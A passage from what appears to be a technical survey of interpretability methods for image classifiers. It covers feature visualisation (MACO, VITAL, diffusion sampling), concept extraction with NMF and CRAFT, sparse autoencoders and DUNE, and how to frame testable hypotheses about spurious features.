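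A generator does not always impose the patterns of its own training data. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator trained on ordinary photographs to produce images for a classifier trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. The images showed the swapped colours, which is reassuring about colour but does not show whether the same holds for shape. Text prompts restrict the images more tightly, and Zhou and colleagues argue that they work poorly for internal features that are hard to put into words.

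### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

The 2017 recipe of Fourier parametrisation and random transformations fails on large modern networks. To find out why, Fel and colleagues generated images for all 1,000 logits of a vision transformer and averaged their frequency spectra. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suspect that amplifying the low frequencies is no longer enough in very deep models.

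Their method, MACO (for "magnitude constrained optimisation"), uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. The same waves with random phases give a cloudy texture. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so MACO fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases φ:

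φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[L(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))], with r = E_{x∼D}|F(x)|

r is the average magnitude of each wave over a set of photographs D, such as ImageNet, and has to be computed only once. r · e^{iφ} combines these magnitudes with the current phases, and F⁻¹ turns the result into an image. τ is a random transformation, and E_τ is the average over such transformations. MACO uses only two, added noise and random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. After 256 steps, the finished image is x* = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ*}). There is no penalty R and no λ to tune, because every candidate already has the frequencies of an average photograph.

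Fixed magnitudes also fix the total contrast of the picture, so some areas may contain texture that does nothing for the target. MACO therefore adds a transparency map. To calculate the gradient for the phases, the computer has to calculate the gradient for the pixels first:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂φ

MACO stores the gradient ∂L/∂x at every step, averages it over the whole run, and makes the areas with little gradient transparent. This adds almost no computation. The resulting transparency mask is effectively a gradient map of the generated image, averaged as in SmoothGrad, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other gradient maps.

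Fel and colleagues tested whether six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 500 of the images. For images from a ResNet, the classifiers recognised it in 82–97% of those made with MACO and 20–64% of those made with the 2017 method. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48–84% and 25–62%. In an ablation, they removed parts of MACO one after another. Removing the transparency map, the crops and the noise raised the logit from 5.12 to 11.7, but it also raised the images' FID, a standard measure of their distance from real photographs of the class, from 211 to 325.

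The fixed magnitudes may make MACO less useful for diagnosis. In a photograph of a chain-link fence, the waves that match the spacing of the mesh are unusually strong, and MACO cannot reproduce that strength. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from natural frequencies to reveal a spurious feature. MACO is still used for other targets. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) shifts a classifier's features towards a phrase such as "vibrant blue plumage" and uses MACO to generate an image that matches the shifted features.

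### VITAL: the statistics of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image whose activations are distributed like those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the photographs are a random selection of its training images. The method matches these distributions in every channel of a few chosen layers.

To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts them. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the generated image, and 2, 0 and 4 in the reference. The method pairs the largest value with the largest and so on, which gives the targets 4, 0 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference:

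((5 − 4)² + (1 − 0)² + (3 − 2)²) / 3 = 1

Given several photographs, VITAL first averages their sorted values. The full loss is the sum of these differences over the layers, plus small penalties for total variation and extreme pixel values.

If an eye detector fires at two positions in a typical photograph of a dog, an image with forty eyes has the wrong distribution of activations, so the loss discourages the repeated patterns common in older methods. But the pairing doesn't account for where the activations occur, which may be why VITAL, like its competitors, handles complex spatial arrangements poorly. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

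Görgün and colleagues measured how often the network under study, and separately a CLIP model, assigned the intended class to the generated images:

| Images | ResNet50 itself | CLIP, for ResNet50 | ViT-L-32 itself | CLIP, for ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.30% | 6.73% | 17.03% | 10.30% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 24.87% | 17.53% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 89.60% | 55.97% |
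| Real photographs | – | 69.11% | – | 65.83% |

MACO does much worse here than in its own paper, where other classifiers recognised most of its ResNet images. The two groups used different network versions and image sizes, so such scores depend heavily on the set-up.

A high score is not always desirable either. If a network recognised shovels by ski trousers, an accurate image would show ski trousers, and CLIP would not classify it as a shovel. VITAL is particularly prone to producing images that don't reflect what the class score depends on, because its standard loss for a class does not include that score. If most photographs of shovels contain snow and the network detects snow in one of the chosen layers, minimising the loss adds snow to the image, even if snow has no effect on the shovel logit. Natural examples have the same ambiguity, as with the bird on the branch.

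VITAL has a partial remedy, which it uses mainly for channels inside the network. It multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the target. For a channel that detects beaks, this reduces the influence of grass that happens to appear in the same photographs. But the relevance scores come from an attribution method, so someone trying to explain a puzzling attribution map would be relying on another attribution.

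The ViT-L-32 results also matter for interpreting images from vision transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same Fourier method to three convolutional networks and a smaller transformer, ViT-B/16. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more abstract and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image. But the Fourier method may be at least partly responsible. Fel and colleagues found that it lets too much fine detail into transformer images, and VITAL produces recognisable images from transformers.

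### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou and colleagues object to looking for a maximum in the first place. The image with the highest activation can be an extreme case that resembles nothing the network normally sees. They propose drawing images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation of the feature, and β determines how strongly the activation counts. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images.

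For example, suppose that 90% of natural images do not activate a feature (s = 0) and the other 10% contain an animal's ear and activate it (s = 3). A noise pattern with s = 20 also occurs once in a trillion images. With β = 1, the three have weights of 0.9, 0.1 · e³ ≈ 2.0 and 10⁻¹² · e²⁰ ≈ 0.0005. About 69% of the samples then show ears and about 0.02% show the noise, whereas a search for the maximum activation would return the noise.

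The researchers draw such samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step they adjust the picture slightly to raise the activation. They tested this on 100 sparse features of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. For comparison, they tuned MACO and a prompt-based method to reach similar activations. On an automatic measure of image quality, their samples scored 0.58, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for the prompt-based method.

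The noise in the example could also be a pattern that the network relies on, and the method would then hide it. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that is unnatural but relevant to the model. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies optimisation to diffusion models themselves, so the generators used as priors are now being studied too.

### One image may show one facet

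Objects in the same class can look very different. Suppose a network scores "shovel" by max(a, b), where a measures how clearly a snow shovel is visible and b does the same for a garden spade. If the initial noise gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, only a affects the score, so the search raises a to 1 and leaves b at 0.1. The finished image shows a snow shovel, but not that a garden spade would score just as high. If the score were a + b, both would appear in one image. Simonyan and colleagues noticed such mixtures in their class images.

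Starting again from different noise might bring out the spade, but in practice different starts often lead to similar images. *Feature Visualization* therefore generates several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image it computes a table of which channels are active together, called a Gram matrix:

G_ij = Σ_(u,v) A_i(u,v) · A_j(u,v)

A_i(u,v) is the activation of channel i at position (u,v). Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records the style of an image rather than its layout. The diversity term compares the tables of all pairs of images a and b:

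C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) cos(G_a, G_b)

C is −2 when two images have identical tables and 0 when no channel is active in both. The search maximises C together with the usual objective.

In GoogLeNet, a single image generated for one channel seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When the researchers added the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. For another channel, the images generated with the term showed several kinds of ball.

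Another way to find facets is to sort the training photographs into clusters and start a search from the average of each. Clusters tend to separate facets more naturally than the diversity term does, but they can only start from what the dataset contains. Activating a second class alongside the first can also reveal facets. "Candle" with "castle" gave a castle on fire, and "candle" with "piano" gave a candle on a piano.

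The diversity term can also mislead. It sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ, and in the ball example it did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues ask how different two images should be, and by what measure, but nobody has a good answer. If only one of several shovel images contains trousers, the trousers may be a real facet or a by-product of the term. Natural examples can help to decide which. For the fur channel, the natural examples included a spoon with a colour and texture much like dog fur.

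## From a highlighted region to the features behind it

The attribution map for a class may pass the earlier checks and still highlight a region that makes no sense. In a late layer of a convolutional network, hundreds of channels may be active in that region, and feature visualisation can generate an image for each. Most of these channels will have had little effect on the prediction, so it helps to find the few that mattered before looking at any images.

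### Scoring the channels

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* demonstrates a way to do this in GoogLeNet. The researcher runs the photograph through the network, chooses a hidden layer and reads off the activations at the highlighted position. A backward pass from the class logit then gives a gradient for each activation. The contribution of channel k at position (i, j) is roughly

A^k_ij · ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

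This is gradient times input, with the activations of a hidden layer in place of the pixels.

Take an invented case. The maps for "lawnmower" keep highlighting the bottom edge of the picture, where there is grass, part of a wheel and somebody's boot. Three channels are active there:

| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Grass | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
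| Boots | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The boot channel contributes most despite being the least active, while the grass channel is the most active and contributes least. An attribution map over positions shows only the total, 5.6, and most people would probably guess that it came mainly from grass. Ranking the channels by gradient alone would not work either, because an inactive channel contributes nothing even if its gradient is large.

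The formula is exact in one common case, the last convolutional block of a ResNet50. The block's output is averaged over positions and then multiplied by a single set of weights, so the contributions of all channels at all positions, plus a constant, add up to the logit. In earlier layers the formula is an approximation, and saturation can distort it as it does a gradient map.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, tested the approximation by adding up the contributions of a whole layer and comparing the sum with the logit. The test covered 20 random classes in several networks, over all the ImageNet validation images. The correlation was close to perfect for most layers, but it fell in very early layers and was far worse at the pixels. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, also disturbed it. A correct total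 does not guarantee that each channel's contribution is correct, since errors can cancel. Still, these results are a good reason to compute contributions for hidden channels instead of pixels.

The researcher can now list the channels by contribution and put a generated image beside each. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls this pairing of activations with generated images a "semantic dictionary". Many of GoogLeNet's entries look like familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur, and the floppy ears help to explain why the network labelled one photograph "Labrador retriever". Replacing the pictures with words would lose information. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it. Other patterns are easy to recognise but have no name, like the column of light where the sun hits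 rippling water.

Checking where else in the photograph a channel was active can also help. A cell in a late layer responds to a much larger part of the picture than the patch beneath it, so the boot channel might be responding to something outside the highlighted region. If the generated image for a channel is unclear, applying the same formula one layer further back, with the channel's activation in place of the class logit, identifies the earlier channels that activated it. The relationship between adjacent layers is almost linear, so the approximation is well justified there.

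To explain why the classifier chose one class over another, we need the gradient of the difference between their logits. If the boot channel has a gradient of 1.5 for "lawnmower" and 1.4 for "shovel", it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 to the lawnmower logit but only 2 × (1.5 − 1.4) = 0.2 to the difference between the two logits. A channel can therefore be important evidence for a class without explaining the mistake.

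### Grouping channels into concepts

Real layers have far more than three channels, and many of them contribute a little. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that going through all these small contributions would take a person hours. Channels also tend to act together. A boot might activate one channel for leather, another for laces and a third for dark curved edges, and the generated image for each would show only a fragment of the boot.

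Matrix factorisation looks for such groups automatically. It starts from a table A with one row per position and one column per channel. In many networks a function called ReLU sets every negative activation to zero, so the table contains no negative numbers. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The computer chooses U and W to make the squared differences between the two sides as small as possible. Each column of W is a concept, a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of U gives the amount of every concept at one position. The researcher chooses the number of concepts in advance.

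Here is a small table that two concepts can describe perfectly:

| Position | Leather | Laces | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

One concept is (1, 2, 0), which a person might call "boot", and the other is (0, 0, 3), or "lawn". Position 1 contains two units of boot, position 2 one unit of each, and position 3 two units of lawn. This example reduces three channels to two concepts, while a real layer might go from 2,048 channels to ten or twenty concepts, with some error.

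The ban on negative numbers means that concepts can only be added. Without it, the computer could describe position 3 as a mixture of boot and lawn minus some boot, which is arithmetically correct but hard to picture. The constraint makes the description less compact, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that the groups also seem more independent and more meaningful. The article's groups describe what the network detected because it factorises activations, but the same method could be applied to contributions to get groups that describe what affected the output.

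Feature visualisation can also target a concept. The search then maximises the mixture of channels in one column of W, rather than a single channel, and ideally produces one picture of a boot instead of three pictures of fragments.

The 2018 article computes a new set of groups for every photograph, so nothing links a group in one photograph to a group in the next. This is awkward when the maps for a whole class are puzzling. CRAFT, the method Fel and colleagues used to explain the astronaut, factorises many photographs together. It takes the images that the network assigned to the class, cuts them into crops, averages each channel over each crop, and runs NMF once on the resulting table. The concepts in W then stay fixed, and CRAFT can describe any new photograph in terms of them.

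For each class, CRAFT uses the photographs that the network assigns to that class, whatever their correct label. If it used only correctly classified photographs of shovels, it could miss the patterns that lead the network to predict "shovel" when there isn't one. For "chain saw", the six most important concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four belong to the person with the saw or to the surroundings.

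A concept that people find meaningful may not matter to the network, so CRAFT measures importance separately. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the result and records the output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

E[Var(Y | all M except M_i)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when every concept except i is held fixed. If the output were 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept would have an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The index also works under saturation. In the earlier example of a car with two wheels, where either wheel was enough, both gradients were zero. Random numbers between 0 and 1 often weaken both wheels so much that the score falls, so both get a positive index. Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance from more than 100,000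 images, and the class logit fell faster when they ranked the concepts by this index than when they used an older ranking based on gradients.

Some concepts remain hard to interpret, possibly because late layers merge different patterns that point to the same class. CRAFT then splits such a concept into parts by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. In a test of whether this helps, volunteers looked at five crops and tried to pick out the one that came from a different concept. People without a background in computer vision succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the parts. Machine-learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than the 20% expected from guessing even with the original concepts, which suggests these were already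 coherent, and splitting them helped slightly.

### The astronaut and the shovel

The heat map for the astronaut came from RISE, an occlusion method. It showed where the evidence was in the image, but not whether the network had responded to the suit, the ground, the shadows or a chance effect of the lighting.

CRAFT described the same photograph in terms of concepts it had extracted for the class "shovel". It produced a heat map for each of the two most influential concepts by treating the amount of that concept as the output and applying an ordinary attribution method to it. The "dirt" concept was strong on the ground and the "ski trousers" concept on the astronaut's legs. Fel and colleagues took both names from the crops in which the concepts were strongest. They suspected that the network had never seen an astronaut's trousers in training.

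The concepts came from other photographs that the network had classified as shovels, so a researcher can test the explanation on new pictures. This makes it much more useful than the heat map. It also accounts for both parts of the picture, which a guess based on the heat map alone might not have done.

The names are the weakest part, because a person has to choose them. CRAFT finds a direction in the network's activations and measures how much the output depends on it, but doesn't identify what the direction stands for. Crops of ski trousers also contain creased cloth, legs in a particular position and perhaps some snow, and the network could be responding to any of these. Generated images can help. For six other examples, Fel and colleagues showed each concept as a few crops next to an image generated for it. If the image for the trouser concept contained folds of cloth but no legs, "creased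 fabric" would be a better name than "ski trousers", and would lead to different predictions about photographs of tents.

There is some evidence that concepts help people more than heat maps do. Fel and colleagues showed participants a model's decisions with explanations, then asked them to predict its decisions on new pictures. Each method's score was the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had learned without explanations. For a biased model that distinguished huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, against 1.34 for Grad-CAM, the best attribution method. CRAFT's score dropped to 1.38 without the heat maps for each concept, so people benefited from knowing both the pattern and its location. For a model that classified leaves, CRAFT's advantage was negligible, at 1.15 against 1.13. For one that confused red foxes with kit foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did better with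 no explanation, and no other method scored above 1.00.

### Starting from the photograph

An image generated from noise shows what activates a feature most strongly, which may look nothing like the photograph being explained. The paper *Feature Accentuation* addresses this problem and illustrates it with a picture of an iguana that activates several class logits in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The attribution maps show which parts of the iguana matter for each class, and the generated images show a typical example of each class, but it is hard to see how the two are related.

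The method in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from the photograph itself and exaggerates whatever the feature responds to there. As in the Fourier parametrisation, the search adjusts a list of wave coefficients z. It maximises

f(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ ‖h(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − h(τ(x₀))‖

f is the activation of the chosen feature or class, x₀ is the original photograph and τ is a random transformation, such as a crop. h stands for the activations of an early hidden layer. The second term penalises the new image if its activations in that layer move away from those of the photograph, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step averages the result over 16 random transformations.

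The choice of the layer h makes a large difference. If the penalty compares pixels, the search finds faint patterns spread over the whole image, much like an adversarial example, and a person sees hardly any change. If it compares activations in a late layer, objects that were not in the photograph appear everywhere. With an early hidden layer, the changes concentrate on details already there. λ also has to be moderate, because a very small value lets the whole picture change and a very large one leaves it almost as it was.

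This makes the method suited to explaining mistakes. InceptionV1 had labelled a picture of a barber's shop as a truck, and increasing the truck logit turned the folds of a curtain into something like the side of a truck. In a picture of archery equipment that the network had labelled "chain saw", the orange tips of the arrows came to resemble a handle and the grey shafts a blade. An image of a truck generated from noise could not have shown that the curtain mattered, since it would not contain one.

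Changing a photograph to strengthen a feature could also mislead. The researchers also increased the logits that the iguana picture suppressed most, including "school bus", and the iguana changed considerably. The network had detected nothing like a school bus in the photograph, but someone who saw only the result might conclude that it had. The opposite error is also possible, because a photograph that already shows a perfect example of the feature may not change at all.

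The proposed remedy is to combine the new image with an attribution map and show the changes only where the original photograph had activated the feature. The usual rescaling of attribution maps would make something look bright even if the feature were absent, so the researchers scale the maps for a feature by its values over many photographs. The school bus map for the iguana can then be blank, which keeps the altered parts hidden. Like MACO's transparency mask, this mask is only as reliable as the attribution behind it.

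The researchers compared activations in all the layers to see whether the network processes accentuated images like photographs. On average, the images' activations resembled those of real photographs of their class slightly more than those photographs' activations resembled one another. This is encouraging, but the penalty is designed to keep activations in the early layers close to those of a real photograph.

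The benefit to people seems small. In an experiment on photographs that activated a feature for unusual reasons, participants chose which of two similar pictures would also activate it. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with natural examples and 58.4% with accentuated images. *Feature Accentuation* reports an advantage for its own method (p = 0.021), but the standard errors it gives are about five points, twice the gap between natural examples and accentuated images.

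### Channels that respond to several things

All this assumes that a feature has one meaning, which isn't true of the GoogLeNet neuron that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. A single generated image gave little sign of the mixture, but when *Feature Visualization* generated several with the diversity term, they included both animal faces and cars. Suppose this neuron makes the largest contribution to "sports car" in some photograph. Someone who had seen only a generated image of a cat's face would naturally conclude that the network confuses cars with cats, although the neuron may just have detected the bodywork.

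A channel that responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, is called polysemantic. The usual explanation, which some researchers dispute, is superposition: a network has more features to represent than it has channels, so it represents each feature as a combination of channels, and the combinations overlap. Cats and cars rarely appear in the same place, so they can share a channel without much confusion. The rest of the network can distinguish them by which other channels are active.

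In that case, it is better to visualise the combination than the single channel. For example, a layer might have a mixed channel, a fur channel and a metal channel. A cat gives the activations (3, 2, 0) and a car gives (3, 0, 2). The mixed channel has the value 3 both times, but the two combinations are easy to tell apart. It is hard to find the right combinations among all the possible ones. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* acknowledged having almost no idea how to choose them. Random combinations often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons did.

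Sparse autoencoders have since become the most common way to look for them. NMF describes one image or class with a few concepts, while a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features that serve for all classes. For a list of activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

z contains the feature activations, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. In the simplest version, training minimises

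‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activations so that most features are zero for any given input. With the numbers above, the autoencoder could learn one feature for the combination (3, 2, 0) and another for (3, 0, 2), and describe each cat or car with a single active feature. The researcher can then score these features by activation times gradient and generate an image for each, as for channels.

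*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an early application of sparse autoencoders to vision, uses the network from the 2017 example. It reports that the autoencoders split some of the polysemantic neurons in the network's early layers into simpler parts. They also found detectors for curves at orientations that had seemed to be missing when researchers looked only at single neurons.

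The evidence from larger models is mostly favourable. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a score for how consistent a feature is. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, as measured by a separate vision model, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. In five layers of a CLIP model, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the type and size of autoencoder. The best feature may not be typical, but about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons.

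People broadly agreed with the score. When they compared two sets of images and chose the more consistent one, their choice matched the score in 79% of cases, rising to 93.5% when the scores were far apart. The autoencoder loses information, however. With at most 20 features active at once, it captured 66.8% of the variation in the activations. Allowing only one active feature made the features more consistent, but the autoencoder then captured 31.3%.

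This loss matters for diagnosis, because whatever caused a strange prediction may be in the part that the autoencoder left out. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, measured the trade-off on DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They replaced its activations with each method's reconstruction and recorded the classification accuracy, along with a coherence score for how similar the images are that activate a unit most:

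| Method | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 82.1% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% |

The basic and JumpReLU autoencoders produced units that were less coherent than the original units. The better autoencoders improved coherence considerably but reduced accuracy by one or two points. The ranking also depends on who judges coherence. When the judges were three models that process both images and text, a relative of NMF ranked first and DUNE second, although the NMF relative reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

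DUNE avoids the loss by splitting a unit instead of approximating the layer. It groups images by which inputs activated the unit. Say a cat-and-car unit adds up 2 × whiskers, 3 × headlights and 1 × curved outline. A cat with whiskers = 1 and outline = 1 gives 2 + 1 = 3, and a car with headlights = 1 and outline = 1 gives 3 + 1 = 4. DUNE would assign the whiskers to one subunit and the headlights to another, and give each half of the outline. The cat then produces 2.5 and 0.5, and the car 0.5 and 3.5. The totals are still 3 and 4, so the rest of the network computes what it did before. According to Bağcı and colleagues, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) had already split channels without changing the network, but that method needed labels.

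DUNE's subunits also have drawbacks. Many are weakly active at the same time, some have negative values, and several may represent the same thing because the method treats each unit separately. But they vary less between runs than autoencoder features do. When Bağcı and colleagues repeated each method on the same data, DUNE's subunits had an average similarity of 91.7% across runs, compared with 86.9% for the most stable autoencoder. Anyone who bases a hypothesis on a single autoencoder feature should train a second autoencoder to see whether the feature reappears.

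A sparse autoencoder also doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one with 8,192 features on the last stage of a network that distinguished 70 families of aircraft. Its reconstructions captured 99.8% of the variance in the activations. Some features were very specific, responding to the windows of business jets, the windows of airliners, or the struts between the wings of biplanes. But one feature responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 and sometimes to the area around its engines, so "parts of a 737" may be a better label for it than "landing gear". The activations divided each image into a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, which made it difficult to locate more precisely what triggered the feature.

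In transformers, the patches where a feature is most active may not contain what caused the activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that showing the most active images or patches works only for features tied to one place. Since attention moves information between patches, a feature can be active on a piece of sky because of an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture. A generated image avoids this problem because the search can change any part of the picture that affects the feature. In a simple example from *SALVE*, which used a convolutional network, the search for an autoencoder feature began with noise, formed circles and ended with objects dimpled like golf balls.

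### Features that count against a class

So far every contribution has been positive. Suppose the lawnmower picture also contains a sheep, and a channel for animal fur has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −1.2. It contributes −3.6, and the total at that position drops from 5.6 to 2.0. On an attribution map the region now looks faint, although it contains strong evidence both for and against the class. If the fur channel's activation were higher, the total could reach zero and the region would look empty. Listing the positive and negative contributions separately avoids mistaking this cancellation for a lack of evidence.

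Negative contributions are harder to interpret. An image that maximises the lawnmower logit will contain no fur, but it won't contain pianos either, so the viewer can learn nothing from the absence. According to Hamblin and colleagues, looking at the photographs with the lowest activation works poorly for hidden features. ReLU turns −5 and −0.1 into the same zero, so a very negative value has the same effect as a slightly negative one, and there is no reason to expect the photographs that produce it to be informative. In the first layer of InceptionV1, these photographs look roughly like the most activating ones with the colours reversed. In later layers the two sets seem unrelated, and people who saw one could not predict the other.

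Hamblin and colleagues instead look for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call maximally tense images. In their example, a duck's bill would activate a feature for bananas because it is yellow and curved, unless other evidence, such as an eye or feathers, inhibited the feature. A photograph of a duck therefore shows what the negative weights are for, unlike a photograph with neither bananas nor ducks. To find such images, they sum the positive and negative contributions from an earlier layer separately and select images where both sums are large in magnitude.

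The researchers applied this method to a unit in InceptionV1 that detects curves. Some of the tense images were easy to understand, because the excitation came from a curve at the right orientation in one part of the image and the inhibition from a curve at the wrong orientation in another. In others, different channels excited and inhibited the unit at the same position, so a heat map could not separate them. For these, the researchers generated one image from the positive contributions and one from the negative, to show which features excited the unit and which inhibited it.

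Superposition makes these results hard to trust in deep layers. When features share channels, an unrelated feature can excite a unit, and the network may need negative weights to cancel the interference. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely cancelled. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same photographs were maximally tense for many different features, as one would expect if much of the tension were interference. A negative contribution from fur might therefore mean that fur is evidence against lawnmowers, or only that fur shares channels with something else.

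Separating the features first should help, and at least one case is promising. *SALVE* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a ResNet-18 classifier with ten ImageNet classes. One of its features responded to towers, including churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening this feature made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches, which have other distinctive parts. Weakening it also made the network slightly better at recognising chain saws, and strengthening it made the network worse at recognising them. The network had apparently learned that a tower is evidence against a chain saw, which no generated image of a chain saw could have shown.

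## From pictures to a hypothesis about the class

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published images they generated for the class "dumbbell". The dumbbells were recognisable but had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that such images could help correct this kind of training mistake.

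They reported no test of this suggestion, which contains two separate claims. The first is that nearly all the training photographs include an arm, which anyone with the dataset can check by counting. The second is that arms raise the network's dumbbell score. Counting arms cannot establish this, because a network may detect something in most photographs of a class without using it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues, in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of a St Bernard on grass, where the grass may account for much of what the network detects but matter little to the label.

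### Four readings of an arm

The network may recognise a dumbbell only when an arm is present, and so miss one lying on the floor. The arm may instead be one of several cues that raise the score, so that other cues can replace it. It may also be a by-product of another feature. If the network relies on fingers closed around a bar, the search will produce fingers, and an image generator trained on photographs will probably add the rest of the arm. Or the picture may contain only a pinkish, tapering smear, which the viewer takes for an arm because they know the class is "dumbbell".

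These readings predict different logits for photographs. The values below are invented, for a network whose dumbbell logit is 10 for a dumbbell held by an arm and 2 for an empty room:

| Reading | Dumbbell and arm | Dumbbell only | Arm only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network needs the arm | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The arm is one cue among several | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The arm came along with another feature, or the viewer imagined it | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

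The last row applies only if painting out the arm leaves the other feature, such as the fingers, in place. To find out whether the arm is imaginary, one can show the generated image to people who do not know the class and ask what they see.

Generating more images would not show whether arms are necessary or merely helpful, because the search produces them in both cases. An object's prominence in the picture also does not show how important it is. In another experiment, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from a photograph of clouds and repeatedly strengthened whatever a layer had detected in it. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each step made it more like a bird, until a detailed bird appeared. An arm with a small effect on the dumbbell logit could become prominent in the same way.

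### What a hypothesis has to state

"The network associates dumbbells with arms" fits every row of the table, so no experiment could refute it. A testable version names the class C, the feature F, the share p of photographs in which F matters and the size d of its effect:

S_c(x) − S_c(x without F) ≥ d for at least a share p of the photographs x

For example, the hypothesis might be that painting out the arm lowers the dumbbell logit by at least 1 in at least 30% of the photographs that the network labels "dumbbell". If the logit falls that much in only 5% of them, the hypothesis is wrong.

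The feature needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. For example, they should agree beforehand whether a gloved hand counts as an arm. The photographs should be those that the network assigns to the class, as in CRAFT. Because painting over any part of a photograph can lower a logit, the experiment also needs a comparison, such as painting out a patch of background of the same size. This comparison justifies the claim that the logit rises because of the arm. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, describes the general form of such tests, which is to alter one or a few factors, hold everything else constant and see whether the output changes.

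Painting out the arm may lower the logit without changing the label, because the "barbell" logit may fall just as much. A hypothesis about why the network scores one class above another should therefore address the difference between their logits.

The share p has to be estimated from the class as a whole. It can't be estimated from a generated image, or from an attribution map, which covers only a single photograph.

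### Sorting a class by strategy

A class strategy is a combination of features by which a network recognises some or all images of a class. To show how the strategies are distributed, Fel and colleagues introduced the strategic cluster graph in 2023. They extract concepts from a class by matrix factorisation, in the layer just before the logits. The logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so each concept's contribution in a photograph is easy to calculate:

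φ_i = u_i · (v_i · w_c)

u_i is the amount of concept i in the photograph, v_i is the mixture of channels that makes up the concept, and w_c contains the weights that connect the channels to class c. Each photograph now has a short list of contributions. A technique called UMAP draws the photographs as points on a plane, with similar lists close together, and the colour of each point shows which concept contributed most.

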